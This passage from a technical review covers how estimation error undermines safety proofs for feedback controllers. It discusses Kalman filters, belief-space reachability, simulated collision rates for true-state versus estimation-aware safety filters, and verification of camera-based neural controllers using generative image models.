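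In the one-dimensional example with the Kalman gain, the true state has a standard deviation of 0.049 around the target with a controller gain of either 0.4 or 2.0, so the safety limit of 1 is 20 standard deviations away. Gain 2.0 failed the error-box analysis with this filter because that analysis let the error change sign at every step. The Gaussian calculation includes the filter's memory, but it assumes that sensor errors are independent and average zero. If the sensor always reads 0.05 too high, the state settles 0.22 from the target under gain 0.4, which is more than four of the calculated standard deviations.

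### What a neural controller changes

With u = π(x̂), the next state depends on the estimate through a nonlinear function, so the pair (x, x̂) does not stay Gaussian. Suppose a robot drives towards an obstacle that extends 0.3 metres to either side of its path. When the robot arrives, its estimated sideways position is Gaussian around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. The network moves the robot half a metre to the left if the estimate is left of centre, and half a metre to the right otherwise.

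A collision is very unlikely because it would require an estimation error of at least 0.2 metres, or four standard deviations. But a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the robot's new position is centred on the obstacle and gives a collision probability of 39%. The Gaussian can also underestimate the risk. If the hazard is instead a wall 0.45 metres away on each side, the Gaussian gives a risk of 44%, while the actual risk is 97%.

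*Amortized Feedback Planning* (Huh, 2026) proves that the filter itself still works in this situation. If the plant is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the distribution of the true state given the measurements remains Gaussian, and its mean and covariance follow the usual Kalman equations, however the controller chooses its commands from past measurements. The filter's prediction uses the exact command, so the command shifts the mean without adding uncertainty. In the example, the estimate ends up on one side or the other, but the error around it is still Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres.

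A proof can follow the filter's estimate and treat the true state as Gaussian-distributed around it. *Correct-by-construction reach-avoid control of partially observable linear stochastic systems* (2021) does this for linear plants. Its planner enlarges the forbidden regions by an error bound calculated in advance and keeps the filter's mean outside the enlarged regions.

Huh's theorem does not cover nonlinear plants. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (2016) points out that a nonlinear plant can turn Gaussian noise into a non-Gaussian state. It uses a linearised joint covariance as an approximation but simulates trajectories with the exact dynamics. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) relies on the LQG-MP calculation and leaves non-Gaussian noise to future work.

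### Reachability for the estimate and its covariance

Paudel and Borquez apply Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to the belief state. They set up the analysis in four steps.

1. The state of the analysis is the estimate x̂ together with the filter's covariance P. If the machine knows some variables exactly, the analysis includes them as they are.
2. The estimate follows the plant's model plus a correction Lν, where ν is the innovation and L = PCᵀR⁻¹. The covariance follows the continuous-time Riccati equation, dP/dt = AP + PAᵀ + Q − PCᵀR⁻¹CP. The last term is the uncertainty that measurements remove.
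3. An adversary chooses the innovation, because nobody can predict it. Each component can be up to κ times its predicted standard deviation: |νᵢ| ≤ κ√Sᵢᵢ, where S = CPCᵀ + R.
4. The failure set grows with the uncertainty in position. If l(p) is the distance from position p to the obstacle, the new failure function is ℓ = l(p̂) − κ√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the position block of P. This eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where the position is least certain.

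The value V is the smallest ℓ reached within the time horizon when the adversary chooses the worst innovations and disturbances and the controller responds with the best commands. If V is positive, the controller can keep the estimate out of the enlarged failure set throughout the horizon.

Lin and colleagues analysed a fixed controller and left the choice of safe commands under uncertainty to future work. Paudel and Borquez address that problem by making the command depend on the belief state, which the controller knows. For instance, if a drone approached a low corridor with a poor velocity estimate, V would be negative at its belief state before it entered, provided the horizon is long enough. A safety filter overrides the learned controller when V gets close to zero.

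### The theorem

Suppose that, given the belief state, the position error is Gaussian with mean zero and the covariance that the filter reports. Paudel and Borquez prove that, whenever V is positive,

P(true position is outside the failure set) ≥ P(χ²ₙ ≤ κ²)

where χ²ₙ is a chi-square variable with as many degrees of freedom as there are position coordinates.

The proof starts from V ≤ ℓ, which means that if V is positive, the estimated position is more than κ√λ from the obstacle. The right-hand side is the probability that the position error lies inside its confidence ellipsoid for κ standard deviations. That ellipsoid extends at most κ√λ from its centre, so when the error lies inside it, the true position is outside the obstacle.

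In two dimensions, the guaranteed probability is 0.989 for κ = 3 and 0.865 for κ = 2. In three dimensions, it is only 0.971 for κ = 3. These figures are pessimistic for a convex obstacle such as a disc, because a line (or a plane in three dimensions) separates the estimate from the obstacle, and only the error perpendicular to it matters. The probability that this error exceeds three standard deviations towards the obstacle is 0.0013, so the guarantee could be 0.9987 in any number of dimensions.

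The theorem also holds if P is larger than the true error covariance. Paudel and Borquez use this for an H-infinity filter, whose P is an upper bound on that covariance. For a nonlinear plant, the bound applies only to the linearised filter, so the theorem holds only while the bound stays valid along the actual trajectory.

### How much larger the unsafe set becomes

Paudel and Borquez compared the belief-state analysis with ordinary reachability on the true state in a pursuit game. Both vehicles move at 0.75 metres per second, and the pursuer tries to get within 0.25 metres of the evader. The evader knows their relative heading exactly but has to estimate the pursuer's position. In the horizontal plane, the belief-state unsafe set was on average 37 times larger than the true-state set when the initial position variance was 0.05, and 13.6 times larger when it was 0.001.

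The enlarged failure set accounts for part of this. With a variance of 0.05, the margin κ√λ is 0.67 metres, so the radius of the collision disc grows from 0.25 to 0.92 metres. The adversary's control of the innovation also contributes. At this variance the filter's gain is 1 and the innovation limit is 0.95, so the adversary can move the estimate at 0.95 metres per second along each axis, faster than either vehicle drives.

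An accurate first estimate helps little because the uncertainty grows quickly. An initial variance of 0.001 gives a margin of only 0.09 metres, but under the Riccati equation the variance reaches 0.039 by the end of the one-second time horizon, which raises the margin to 0.59 metres. A check that used only the initial covariance would miss this growth.

These ratios do not measure how much a true-state proof overstates safety in a typical system. Paudel and Borquez chose large noise to make the effect visible, and an adversarial innovation makes the belief-state set larger than random measurements would.

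The covariance can also depend on the route. In another example, a car measures its position relative to a beacon, and the noise variance rises from 0.01 at the beacon to 0.35 at the farthest corner of the map. The margin around the obstacle varies from about 0.3 metres near the beacon to about 1.2 metres far from it, whereas a fixed margin would have to be large enough for the worst location. The value function accounts for this variation, so the best command may keep the car where its measurements are accurate.

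### What can invalidate the guarantee

The theorem applies to each instant separately, and Paudel and Borquez leave a guarantee for the whole trajectory to future work. A larger κ can partly compensate for the missing guarantee. In two dimensions, κ = 4.3 reduces the risk at each instant to 0.01%, so the combined risk over 100 instants is at most 1%. But this bound does not cover the motion between those instants, and it requires a margin 43% wider than κ = 3 does.

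V also has to stay positive, and the analysis ensures this only if the innovation stays within its limits. Whether these limits are a conservative choice, as Paudel and Borquez describe them, depends on the length of time considered. Their theory treats the sensor as a continuous source of white noise, whose accumulated effect grows with the square root of time. In the pursuit game, with the variance at 0.05, random corrections move the estimate along one axis by a standard deviation of 0.07 metres in a tenth of a second. The adversary can move it by at most 0.095 metres in that time, and random corrections exceed this in 18% of such intervals. The adversary can move the estimate by more than three standard deviations of the random movement only over periods longer than half a second. A sudden shift in the estimate near the boundary could therefore make V negative even if the controller acts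 correctly.

The most demanding assumption is that the filter reports the correct covariance. If the actual errors have twice the reported standard deviation, the guarantee for κ = 3 in two dimensions falls from 0.989 to 0.675. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) notes that a filter that underestimates its own errors can also diverge, in which case no fixed correction to the covariance would be enough.

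An engineer can instead calibrate the margin on recorded or simulated runs. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) takes this approach because the Kalman filter's assumptions rarely hold in practice. For example, the engineer could collect 999 runs and record the largest ratio of the position error to √λ in each. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest ratio is no higher than the 990th smallest of these values with at least 99% probability. Using that value as κ would cover the position errors of an entire run, though V would still have to remain positive. The calibration runs would need the same safety filter as the deployed machine, because the safety filter can change the route and therefore the errors.

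### A value function that is itself a neural network

A covariance matrix for n estimated variables has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries. Adding the n estimates themselves gives the analysis 9 dimensions for three variables, 27 for six and 90 for twelve. Paudel and Borquez reduce the number of dimensions by treating some variables as known. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, they estimate only the two position coordinates and assume that the other four (tilt, two velocity components and rotation rate) are known exactly, which gives 9 dimensions instead of 27.

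Nine dimensions are still too many for a grid, so Paudel and Borquez use a method called DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate V. The network takes the belief state and the time as inputs. Training reduces the error in the reachability equation at randomly sampled points and also uses examples from model predictive control. Training for the six-dimensional pursuit game took about 1.8 hours on one graphics processor.

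A trained network satisfies the equation only approximately, so a positive output does not prove that V is positive. The pursuit game allows a partial check. If the position error starts with the same variance in every direction, the variances stay equal, and the problem reduces exactly to four dimensions. Paudel and Borquez solved this smaller problem on a grid of 10.5 million points and compared the results with the network's.

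| Initial position variance | Share of the grid's unsafe set that the network marks as safe |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8.5% |
| 0.019 | 3.9% |
| 0.033 | 4.4% |
| 0.050 | 4.5% |

The comparison does not cover beliefs with unequal variances or correlated errors, or the nine-dimensional problems. The safety filter intervenes when the network's output falls to 0.05 rather than zero, which should catch some of the missed states. Paudel and Borquez mention methods that give formal assurances for learned value functions. Such a method would be needed before the theorem could apply to the deployed filter.

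### Verifying the filter's own software

The covariance must also remain valid when the computer rounds numbers. Suppose a quantity has a variance of 10 before a measurement, and the sensor's noise variance is 0.001. The filter weights the innovation by g = 10/10.001 = 0.9999, and the new variance is (1 − g)·10, or about 0.001. If the software keeps only three decimal places, g rounds to 1, and both the new variance and the safety margin κ√λ become zero. The filter then assigns zero uncertainty to its estimate and, if its model contains no disturbance, gives no weight to later measurements.

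When a filter estimates several variables, rounding can produce a negative variance in some direction. *Quantitative Verification of Kalman Filters*, by Evangelidis and Parker, checks for such failures with probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event in a finite random model. Their tool builds the model from the filter's Java code. Each state of the model contains the true system state, the measurement, the estimate and the covariance. To keep the number of states finite, the tool replaces the Gaussian noise with noise that takes only two to six values.

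The filters tested track an object's position and velocity from position measurements. When the software rounded to three decimal places, the standard filter's covariance matrix was certain to become invalid within four steps. Two alternative designs, which store factors of the matrix instead of the matrix, kept it valid for all 20 steps tested. With four to six decimal places, all three designs kept it valid.

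The failure probability was exactly zero or one in every case because the covariance equations of a linear Kalman filter do not contain the measurements, so a single run would have revealed the same failure. Three decimal places is far coarser than ordinary single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The result is therefore a stress test and does not predict how real machines would behave.

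Probabilities matter more in Evangelidis and Parker's other test, which checks whether the innovations match the filter's predictions. About 95% of the innovations should fall within two predicted standard deviations, so passing requires 17 of the 18 steps checked. With the smallest disturbance variance they tried, only 7 of the 18 fell within that range. They then raised the variance that the filter assumes, a common way of tuning it. The standard filter reached at most 16, while a version with a fixed gain passed at 13 of the 55 larger variances.

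These tests used only two noise values, each about 0.8 standard deviations from zero. This simplified noise has 64% of the real variance and no extreme values, so a badly tuned filter can look better than it is. In a shorter test, using six values instead of two raised the average squared innovation, relative to its predicted variance, from 3.27 to 3.92, but it also increased the time to build the model from 0.1 to 375 seconds. The method currently covers linear filters without a controller in the loop. Even these two-variable examples produced about a million states after 20 steps.

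Engineers can also avoid some numerical failures by changing how the filter computes the covariance. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends filters that store a square root of the covariance, or the Joseph form of the update, which for one variable is (1 − g)²P + g²R. In the rounding example, the Joseph form gives the correct variance of 0.001 even when g rounds to 1. Evangelidis and Parker caution that it requires more computation and can still be affected by rounding.

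Other work verifies an estimator's mathematics or the code generated from it. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for an observer that estimates which way is up for a humanoid robot. Assuming exact sensor readings, it proves that the estimate converges from every physically possible starting error to either the true vertical or its exact opposite. *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013) describes a code generator that adds ellipsoidal bounds on the observer's variables to the program and carries them through the code so that a checker can confirm them.

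Aviation relies on standards instead of a complete formal proof. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the DO-229 standard specifies the type and number of tests for Kalman filters in aircraft positioning, and certification combines these tests with mathematical analysis. This certification depends on detailed statistical models of satellite and atmospheric errors. A robot that estimates its position from camera images in an unfamiliar building has no comparable error model.

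## How often does a safety check made for the true state fail on an estimate?

A proof can show whether estimation error could ever cause a collision, but measuring how often it does requires running the same safety check on the true state and on an estimate. Few researchers have published such comparisons. The most detailed evidence comes from Paudel and Borquez, who ran a filter designed for the true state on estimates in three simulations. Between 24% and 71% of the runs ended in a collision.

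### What a fair comparison needs

Only the state that the safety check reads should change between runs. The plant, controller, starting states, disturbances and sensor noise must stay the same, which is easy in simulation because software can replay the random numbers. The controller should read the estimate in every run, even when the safety check reads the true state. Otherwise, part of the difference between runs would come from the controller performing worse on the estimate.

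Each starting state then needs at least three runs: one without a safety check, one with the check using the true state, and one with the same check using the estimate. If 30% of runs end in a collision when the check uses the estimate and 2% when it uses the true state, estimation error accounts for the difference of 28 percentage points. Without the true-state run, nobody can separate estimation error from other causes, such as gusts that the check ignores. A further run with a margin for estimation error measures the margin's benefits and drawbacks.

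The result also depends on where the runs start. If the estimation error in the one-dimensional loop with gain 2.0 and a safety limit of 1 is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, a run that starts at the edge of the safe set has a 25% chance of leaving it on the first step, while a run that starts at 0.5 cannot leave it on that step. A true-state proof certifies both starting points, so a failure rate is hard to interpret unless the starting points are known.

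### Three simulations with a true-state filter

The true-state filter in each simulation comes from ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It lets the nominal controller act until the value V falls to 0.05, then switches to the safest command. Paudel and Borquez fed it the estimate as if it were the state. They compared it with a belief barrier function, the estimation-aware filter described in the previous section, and versions of the true-state filter that add a constant margin. Within each simulation, they tested every filter with the same starting states and noise.

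The first simulation is the pursuit game from the previous section. The evader tries to hold its course, while the pursuer knows the true state and always turns in the most dangerous direction. Paudel and Borquez combined 15 starting positions with 500 noise sequences, giving 7,500 five-second runs for each filter and initial variance.

In the second, the planar quadrotor from the previous section flies towards a goal behind an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. Its first position estimate has a standard deviation of 0.15 metres along each axis. The wind always pushes in the worst direction. The quadrotor flew 2,000 six-second runs with each filter.

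In the third simulation, the car that measures its position relative to a beacon drives away from the beacon at 1 metre per second towards a goal, with an obstacle of the same size in between. No sensor measures the car's heading, and there is no adversary. The car drove 2,000 eight-second runs with each filter.

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision. The quadrotor and car results use margins that cover κ = 3 standard deviations.

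| Filter | Pursuit, initial variance 0.001 | Pursuit, 0.025 | Pursuit, 0.05 | Quadrotor | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 100 | 93.4 |
| True-state filter on the estimate | 30.4 | 26.9 | 24.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| The same with a smaller constant margin | 10.7 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| The same with a larger constant margin | 7.2 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief barrier function | 7.7 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
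| Estimation-aware filter | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The true-state filter fails mainly because it acts too late. It is designed to act only at the last safe moment, which leaves almost no room for error. If the car is heading straight for the centre of the obstacle, it has to start turning at least 1.04 metres away, even at its top turning rate of 1.2 radians per second. The true-state filter first acted at an average true distance of 0.98 metres, and the estimation-aware filter at 2.11 metres.

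In the pursuit simulation, the true-state filter often did not intervene at all. At the lowest initial variance, it intervened in 22.8% of runs, but 30.4% ended in a collision, so in at least 7.6% of runs the pursuer caught the evader without the filter intervening. When it did intervene, it took 1.4 to 1.8 seconds on average to do so, compared with 0.16 to 0.63 seconds for the estimation-aware filter.

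Constant margins also worked less well against the pursuer. According to Paudel and Borquez, corrections from new measurements gradually used up the margin by repeatedly pushing the estimate into the enlarged unsafe set, even when the evader used the best command.

The estimation-aware filter's 2.5% collision rate is consistent with its guarantee, which limits the risk at each instant to 1.1% but does not limit the risk over a whole run. Errors in the learned value function could also have caused some of these collisions. For the quadrotor with κ = 2, the guarantee allows a risk of 13.5% at each instant, yet only 1.55% of runs ended in a collision.

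### What the margin costs

In the pursuit simulation, the estimation-aware filter took over in 91% to 100% of runs, but without a filter only 25% to 31% of runs ended in a collision. So at every noise level, at least 65% of all runs were ones in which the filter took over but the evader would have escaped without it.

The drawback was smaller in the other two simulations. In the table below, total correction is the difference between the filtered and nominal commands, added up over the run. Its units differ between the two machines.

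| Filter (κ = 3) | Quadrotor: distance at first action (m) | Quadrotor: mean clearance (m) | Quadrotor: total correction | Car: distance at first action (m) | Car: share of time active | Car: total correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-state filter on the estimate | 0.78 | −0.08 | 3.47 | 0.98 | 19% | 0.98 |
| With a smaller constant margin | 1.29 | 0.43 | 3.39 | 1.79 | 29% | 2.71 |
| With a larger constant margin | 1.63 | 0.79 | 3.61 | 2.40 | 49% | 5.25 |
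| Estimation-aware filter | 1.41 | 0.49 | 2.93 | 2.11 | 29% | 3.34 |

For the quadrotor, the estimation-aware filter made smaller corrections than the true-state filter, probably because an early correction can be gentler. It took a wider detour, but its closest run still passed within about 3 cm of the obstacle. For the car, the true-state filter's low total correction is misleading because most of its runs were cut short by a collision.

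These results support having some margin more strongly than they support the estimation-aware filter. The car had three collisions in 2,000 runs with the smaller constant margin and none with the estimation-aware filter, but chance could easily produce that difference. The constant margin also needed 19% less correction. For the quadrotor, a constant margin of 0.55 metres (the larger margin with κ = 2) prevented every collision. Its mean clearance was 0.52 metres, about the same as the estimation-aware filter's with κ = 3, but it needed 18% more correction.

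A constant margin works this well only if its size is suitable. Paudel and Borquez derived the size from the filter's covariance, using either its steady-state value or the largest value in the region they analysed. An engineer without a good covariance model would have to find the right size by trial and error.

### How much of this is due to estimation error?

None of the three simulations tested the true-state filter on the true state. This matters most for the pursuit simulation, where random process noise also moves the vehicles. Over one second, the resulting change in their relative position has a standard deviation of 0.22 metres along each axis, nearly the collision distance of 0.25 metres. The true-state analysis accounts for the pursuer's turns but not for this noise, so some runs might have ended in a collision even if the filter had used the true state, and the number can't be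 determined from the results.

Paudel and Borquez attribute the car's failures to estimation error alone, although their model also includes process noise. Estimation error is the more likely cause of most of the collisions, because the car's position estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.22 metres near the obstacle, while process noise amounts to only 0.07 metres over one second.

The noise in the pursuit and quadrotor simulations was deliberately large. In the pursuit simulation, the position estimate settles at a standard deviation of 0.22 metres, and the vehicles collide when they are 0.25 metres apart. A machine whose position error is a few per cent of the obstacle's size should have far fewer collisions. The simulations also used the true state to make the pursuer and the wind as harmful as possible, whereas real gusts do not behave this way.

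The starting positions also affect the pursuit results. Paudel and Borquez placed the pursuer 0.3 metres outside the estimation-aware filter's unsafe set, which grows with the initial variance, so the pursuer started farther away in runs with a poorer first estimate. This probably explains why collisions became rarer as the initial variance rose, even without a filter. The rows for different variances therefore can't show how collisions depend on noise.

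All three nominal controllers are simple control laws. The only neural networks in these simulations are the value functions that some of the filters use.

### Smaller errors and a different filter

Testing a range of error sizes gives a fairer comparison, because an error of zero gives the result for the true state. In their planar test, Rober and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs per filter at each maximum position error from 0 to 0.5 metres, in steps of 0.1 metres. Collisions with the ordinary barrier filter became more common as the error grew. The robust barrier function that adapts online had no collisions up to 0.2 metres, but had some from 0.3 metres on.

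On the 12-variable quadrotor, the ordinary filter let one run in 1,000 become unsafe at the 0.1 error level and 17.7% at the 0.3 level. The obstacle's radius was 0.25 metres, so failures became common only when the error could exceed that radius. Without a filter, every run was unsafe at the 0.1 level and 81.9% were at 0.3. The larger error made the unfiltered quadrotor safer, presumably because it sometimes steered the quadrotor past the obstacle by accident.

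One unsafe run in 1,000 is far below the 70.8% in Paudel and Borquez's quadrotor simulation, which had larger errors and adversarial wind. The filters also differ in when they act. A reachability filter waits until the edge of the unsafe set, while a barrier filter starts limiting the approach earlier, which leaves an unplanned margin for error. How much a true-state check overstates safety therefore depends on how late the check acts, as well as on the sensor.

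At the 0.1 level, taking the worst case of F over the possible states raised the average flight time from 4.50 to 4.53 seconds, while the learned margin left it at 4.50. Requiring one command that is safe for every possible state raised it to 4.59 seconds, and 3% of flights ran out of time.

These rates may not apply to a machine with a Kalman filter, because the filter's error changes as measurements arrive instead of staying constant during a run.

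### A learned controller with degraded satellite navigation

Almost no published comparison changes only the state information a neural controller receives, but *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) does. The controller is a network that keeps small delivery drones apart by telling each one to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. Zongo and Wei trained it with reinforcement learning on exact positions and speeds, then tested it on degraded ones in simulated traffic of about 65 aircraft.

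An adversary chose the errors to make other aircraft seem farther away and less likely to converge. A parameter R set the strength of the degradation, and at R = 1 each position coordinate could be wrong by up to 60 metres and each speed by up to 2 metres per second. Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes for each setting and counted a near collision whenever two aircraft came within 100 metres.

They also tested a correction that moves the other aircraft closer in the network's input. With R assumed to be 0.7, it shifts each of two aircraft 42 metres towards the other in each coordinate.

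| R | Largest error per position coordinate (m) | Near collisions per episode, degraded input | Near collisions per episode, corrected input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true state) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 15 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 21 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

An error of 15 metres, small compared with the 100-metre limit, raised the rate of near collisions almost tenfold. The correction removed most of this increase. With exact data, the correction seems to have raised the rate, since the network then reacted to dangers that weren't there. However, rates of 0.02 and 0.08 correspond to roughly two and eight near collisions in 100 episodes, so the difference could be due to chance.

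The correction's effect depended on the assumed size of the error, R. When the correction assumed R = 0.1, the network did almost as badly as with no correction once the real R reached 0.25. When the data were exact, assuming R = 1 caused more near collisions than using no correction.

Zongo and Wei also tried a barrier filter that used the same worst-case positions to override the network's commands, but it brought almost no improvement. When the filter assumed the largest errors, it overrode nearly every command at low degradation without making the traffic safer, so frequent intervention is not evidence of safety. They suggest that the filter's one-second look-ahead disrupted longer manoeuvres that the network had learned.

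Nobody had proved this controller safe on the true state, so the experiment measures how much the controller's performance dropped, not how often a proof failed. The errors were also adversarial, and ordinary satellite errors would probably cause fewer near collisions.

### What other tests add

*Multi-Agent Feedback Motion Planning using Probably Approximately Correct Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) simulated several vehicles crossing paths to find the noise level at which collisions begin. It used 50 trials and measurement noise between 0 and 1.0. Collisions started at 0.1 when the planner did not account for the noise and at 0.2 when it did. Adding a rule for steering around other vehicles raised these thresholds to 0.6 and 0.7 respectively, a much larger gain than accounting for the noise gave. The thresholds are rough, because 50 trials without a collision are compatible with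 a collision rate of about 6%.

The hardware evidence is mostly demonstrations. In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), a robust barrier filter kept a tracked robot safe outdoors while the robot estimated its position from a camera and inertial sensors. The walking-robot trials described earlier compared two filters on the same kind of estimate. Rober and colleagues had a motion-capture system in the room, so they could have also run the ordinary filter on the robot's true position and directly measured how much worse it does on an estimate.

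The noise-free benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe could become paired tests if their developers added a noise level that users can raise from zero.

### Finding the largest error a proof tolerates

An engineer who has a true-state proof can work out how much estimation error it allows. Suppose the proof shows that a set is invariant and that every next state stays at least a distance m inside it. If the network's output changes by at most ℓ per unit of input, and the next state by at most ℓ_u per unit of command, then every error up to m/(ℓ·ℓ_u) is safe. In the one-dimensional loop with gain 2.0, this quick estimate gives 0.2/2 = 0.1, which is the exact limit. For a network with ℓ = 100 and the same margin, it gives only 0.002, which may be far below the true limit. A more precise answer takes six steps.

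1. Repeat the existing proof with the error bound set to zero, using the tool that will handle the larger errors. If it fails here, the tool's bounds are too loose, and later failures would say little about the sensor.
2. Record the estimator's errors beside a more accurate reference and choose an error box with matching proportions. A single scale factor then makes the box larger or smaller.
3. Treat the error as an adversarial input and repeat the proof. Double the scale factor until the proof fails, then bisect between the last success and the first failure. This works because a larger box contains every error in a smaller one.
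4. At the smallest scale that failed, look for a specific error sequence that causes a collision in simulation. If one exists, the limit is real. If the search finds none, the tool may simply be too cautious, and the controller may tolerate more.
5. Compare the largest proved box with the estimator's hard bound or, if it has none, with the share of recorded errors that the box contains.
6. Run paired simulations with realistic noise to find out how often failures occur beyond the proved limit. If none of 3,000 independent runs fails, the failure rate for those starting states and that noise is probably below 0.1%.

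If the one-dimensional loop with gain 2.0 starts at the target and has to stay within the limit of 1 for ten steps, an error of up to ε can push the state to 8.93ε. The proof succeeds for ε = 0.05 and 0.1 and fails for 0.2. Bisection then gives failures at 0.15, 0.125 and 0.1125 and a success at 0.106, so the largest tolerated error is between 0.106 and 0.1125. This figure is only meaningful together with a time horizon, because it would be 0.169 for four steps and 0.1 for an unlimited time.

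Lin and colleagues followed much the same procedure for the taxiing aircraft. At the speed of their analyses, a ten-step bisection would take less than half a minute for the aircraft and about five hours for their neural rover controller, mostly to bound the network's output.

The proportions of the box matter because a larger error in one variable can reduce the error the system tolerates in another. For the taxiing aircraft, constant errors in heading and position both shift the final path sideways, and the two shifts can add up. The aircraft would stay on the runway with a heading error of up to about 17 degrees if its position estimates were perfect, but only up to about 12 degrees if they could be wrong by 3 metres. An engineer choosing between two sensors should therefore repeat the search for several box shapes.

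If the largest proved box is smaller than the estimator's errors, the controller may still be safe, because the box leaves out the observer's memory. Before changing the controller or buying a better sensor, the engineer can repeat step 3 with the observer's equation in place of the box and the sensor noise as the adversarial input.

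## What is an error bound worth when the estimator is a neural network reading images?

The manufacturer of a rangefinder can test it and state how far a reading may be off, but nobody can do the same for a neural network that estimates a position from camera images, because nobody can list the images it will receive. An error bound for such a network has to come from a model of the camera or from recorded errors. A proof that uses the bound holds in deployment only if the model or recordings match the images the camera produces there.

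### How image errors differ from sensor noise

The sensor equation y = h(x) + v requires a formula for h. A camera image depends on the state and on everything else in view. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. To check this, a verifier would need a mathematical description of all such images, covering every type of car, weather and background, and no such description exists.

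A verifier can easily check what happens if each pixel changes by a few per cent. But as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, this check misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway.

The estimator's error also varies with the state and the surroundings. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes robots that follow a leader by camera and estimate its position less accurately near the edge of the image. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds separate error models for bright and dark images of a taxiway. Pooling the two can understate the error rate on dark images. If 1% of bright images and 20% of dark ones produce a large error, and one image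 in ten is dark, the pooled rate is 2.9%, but an aircraft taxiing at dusk faces a rate of 20%.

Errors on successive images are usually related, because the images show nearly the same scene in the same light. If the same shadow causes errors in 100 estimates in a row, averaging those estimates may not reduce the error at all, and a Kalman filter that assumes independent errors will compute a covariance that is far too small.

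*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats missed detections separately from measurement noise. A network that overlooks the car ahead returns no distance, so a bound on the distance error doesn't apply.

### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator, a network that draws an image from a state and a few extra numbers called latent variables. They trained it against a second network, which was trained to distinguish its images from real ones. The latent variables stand for whatever changes the image while the state stays the same, such as the visibility of the runway markings. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network that computes a command from the state and the latent variables. For their taxiing aircraft, this network has four inputs instead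 of 128 pixels, so existing verifiers can analyse it.

The generator was trained on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The analysis divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. The equations of motion then gave the cells the aircraft could enter next. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft settles near the centre line within 16 seconds.

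This guarantee covers only images that the generator can draw. To test the generator, Katz and colleagues searched for the generated image closest to each training image, and found good matches. But the training images all came from the same stretch of runway, so the test did not cover wet surfaces or other airports. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables by a fifth because the generator drew flawed images near the ends. This had little effect on the matches, but it removed some images from the proof.

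Cai and colleagues tightened the analysis by keeping the link between state and command and by analysing several steps at once. For the same aircraft, the set of states where it finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 240. They also verified an emergency braking system with larger networks and 24 times as many pixel values. Its state space had 10,000 cells, and the controller chose a braking force 20 times per second.

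Analysing one step at a time could not prove any cell safe, even one where the car was 60 metres from the obstacle and almost stationary. That car moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but each cell is 60 cm long. The analysis marks the whole neighbouring cell as reachable, then the next one, until it reaches the obstacle. Analysing three steps at once proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found 3,463 cells unsafe, leaving 3,868 undecided. Reducing the control rate to five decisions per second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, although braking became slightly worse. Most of the undecided cells at the higher rate were therefore due to the grid, not the camera or controller.

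### Better proofs about fewer images

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so their generator draws exactly one image for each state. They argue that latent variables have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow a wide range of values for them and ends up checking images that the camera would never produce.

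They compared the two kinds of generator on four simulated 20-step tasks. Without latent variables, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The image network caused most of the remaining looseness. Its share averaged 67% to 78%, depending on the task, and was larger for larger sets of starting states.

Their results also show why image similarity is a poor test of a camera model. For a task in which a car has to climb a hill, they trained one generator only to reproduce the images and another to both reproduce the images and lead to the same commands. The first generator's images were slightly more accurate, but the error in the resulting commands was 13 times as large. Over a run, the simulated car deviated from the real loop by 3.05% of the state range with the first generator and 0.07% with the second.

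For the braking car, the average deviation was 4.45% even with the better generator, so a proof with a smaller margin might not hold with the original camera images. After 800 seconds of computing, 56% of the car's starting set was still undecided.

Without the latent variables, the generator produces only one image per state, so it can't represent the same road in both sun and rain. The proof becomes tighter partly because it covers fewer images. Geng, Li and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the loop with the generator, and they leave transfer to the real system for future work.

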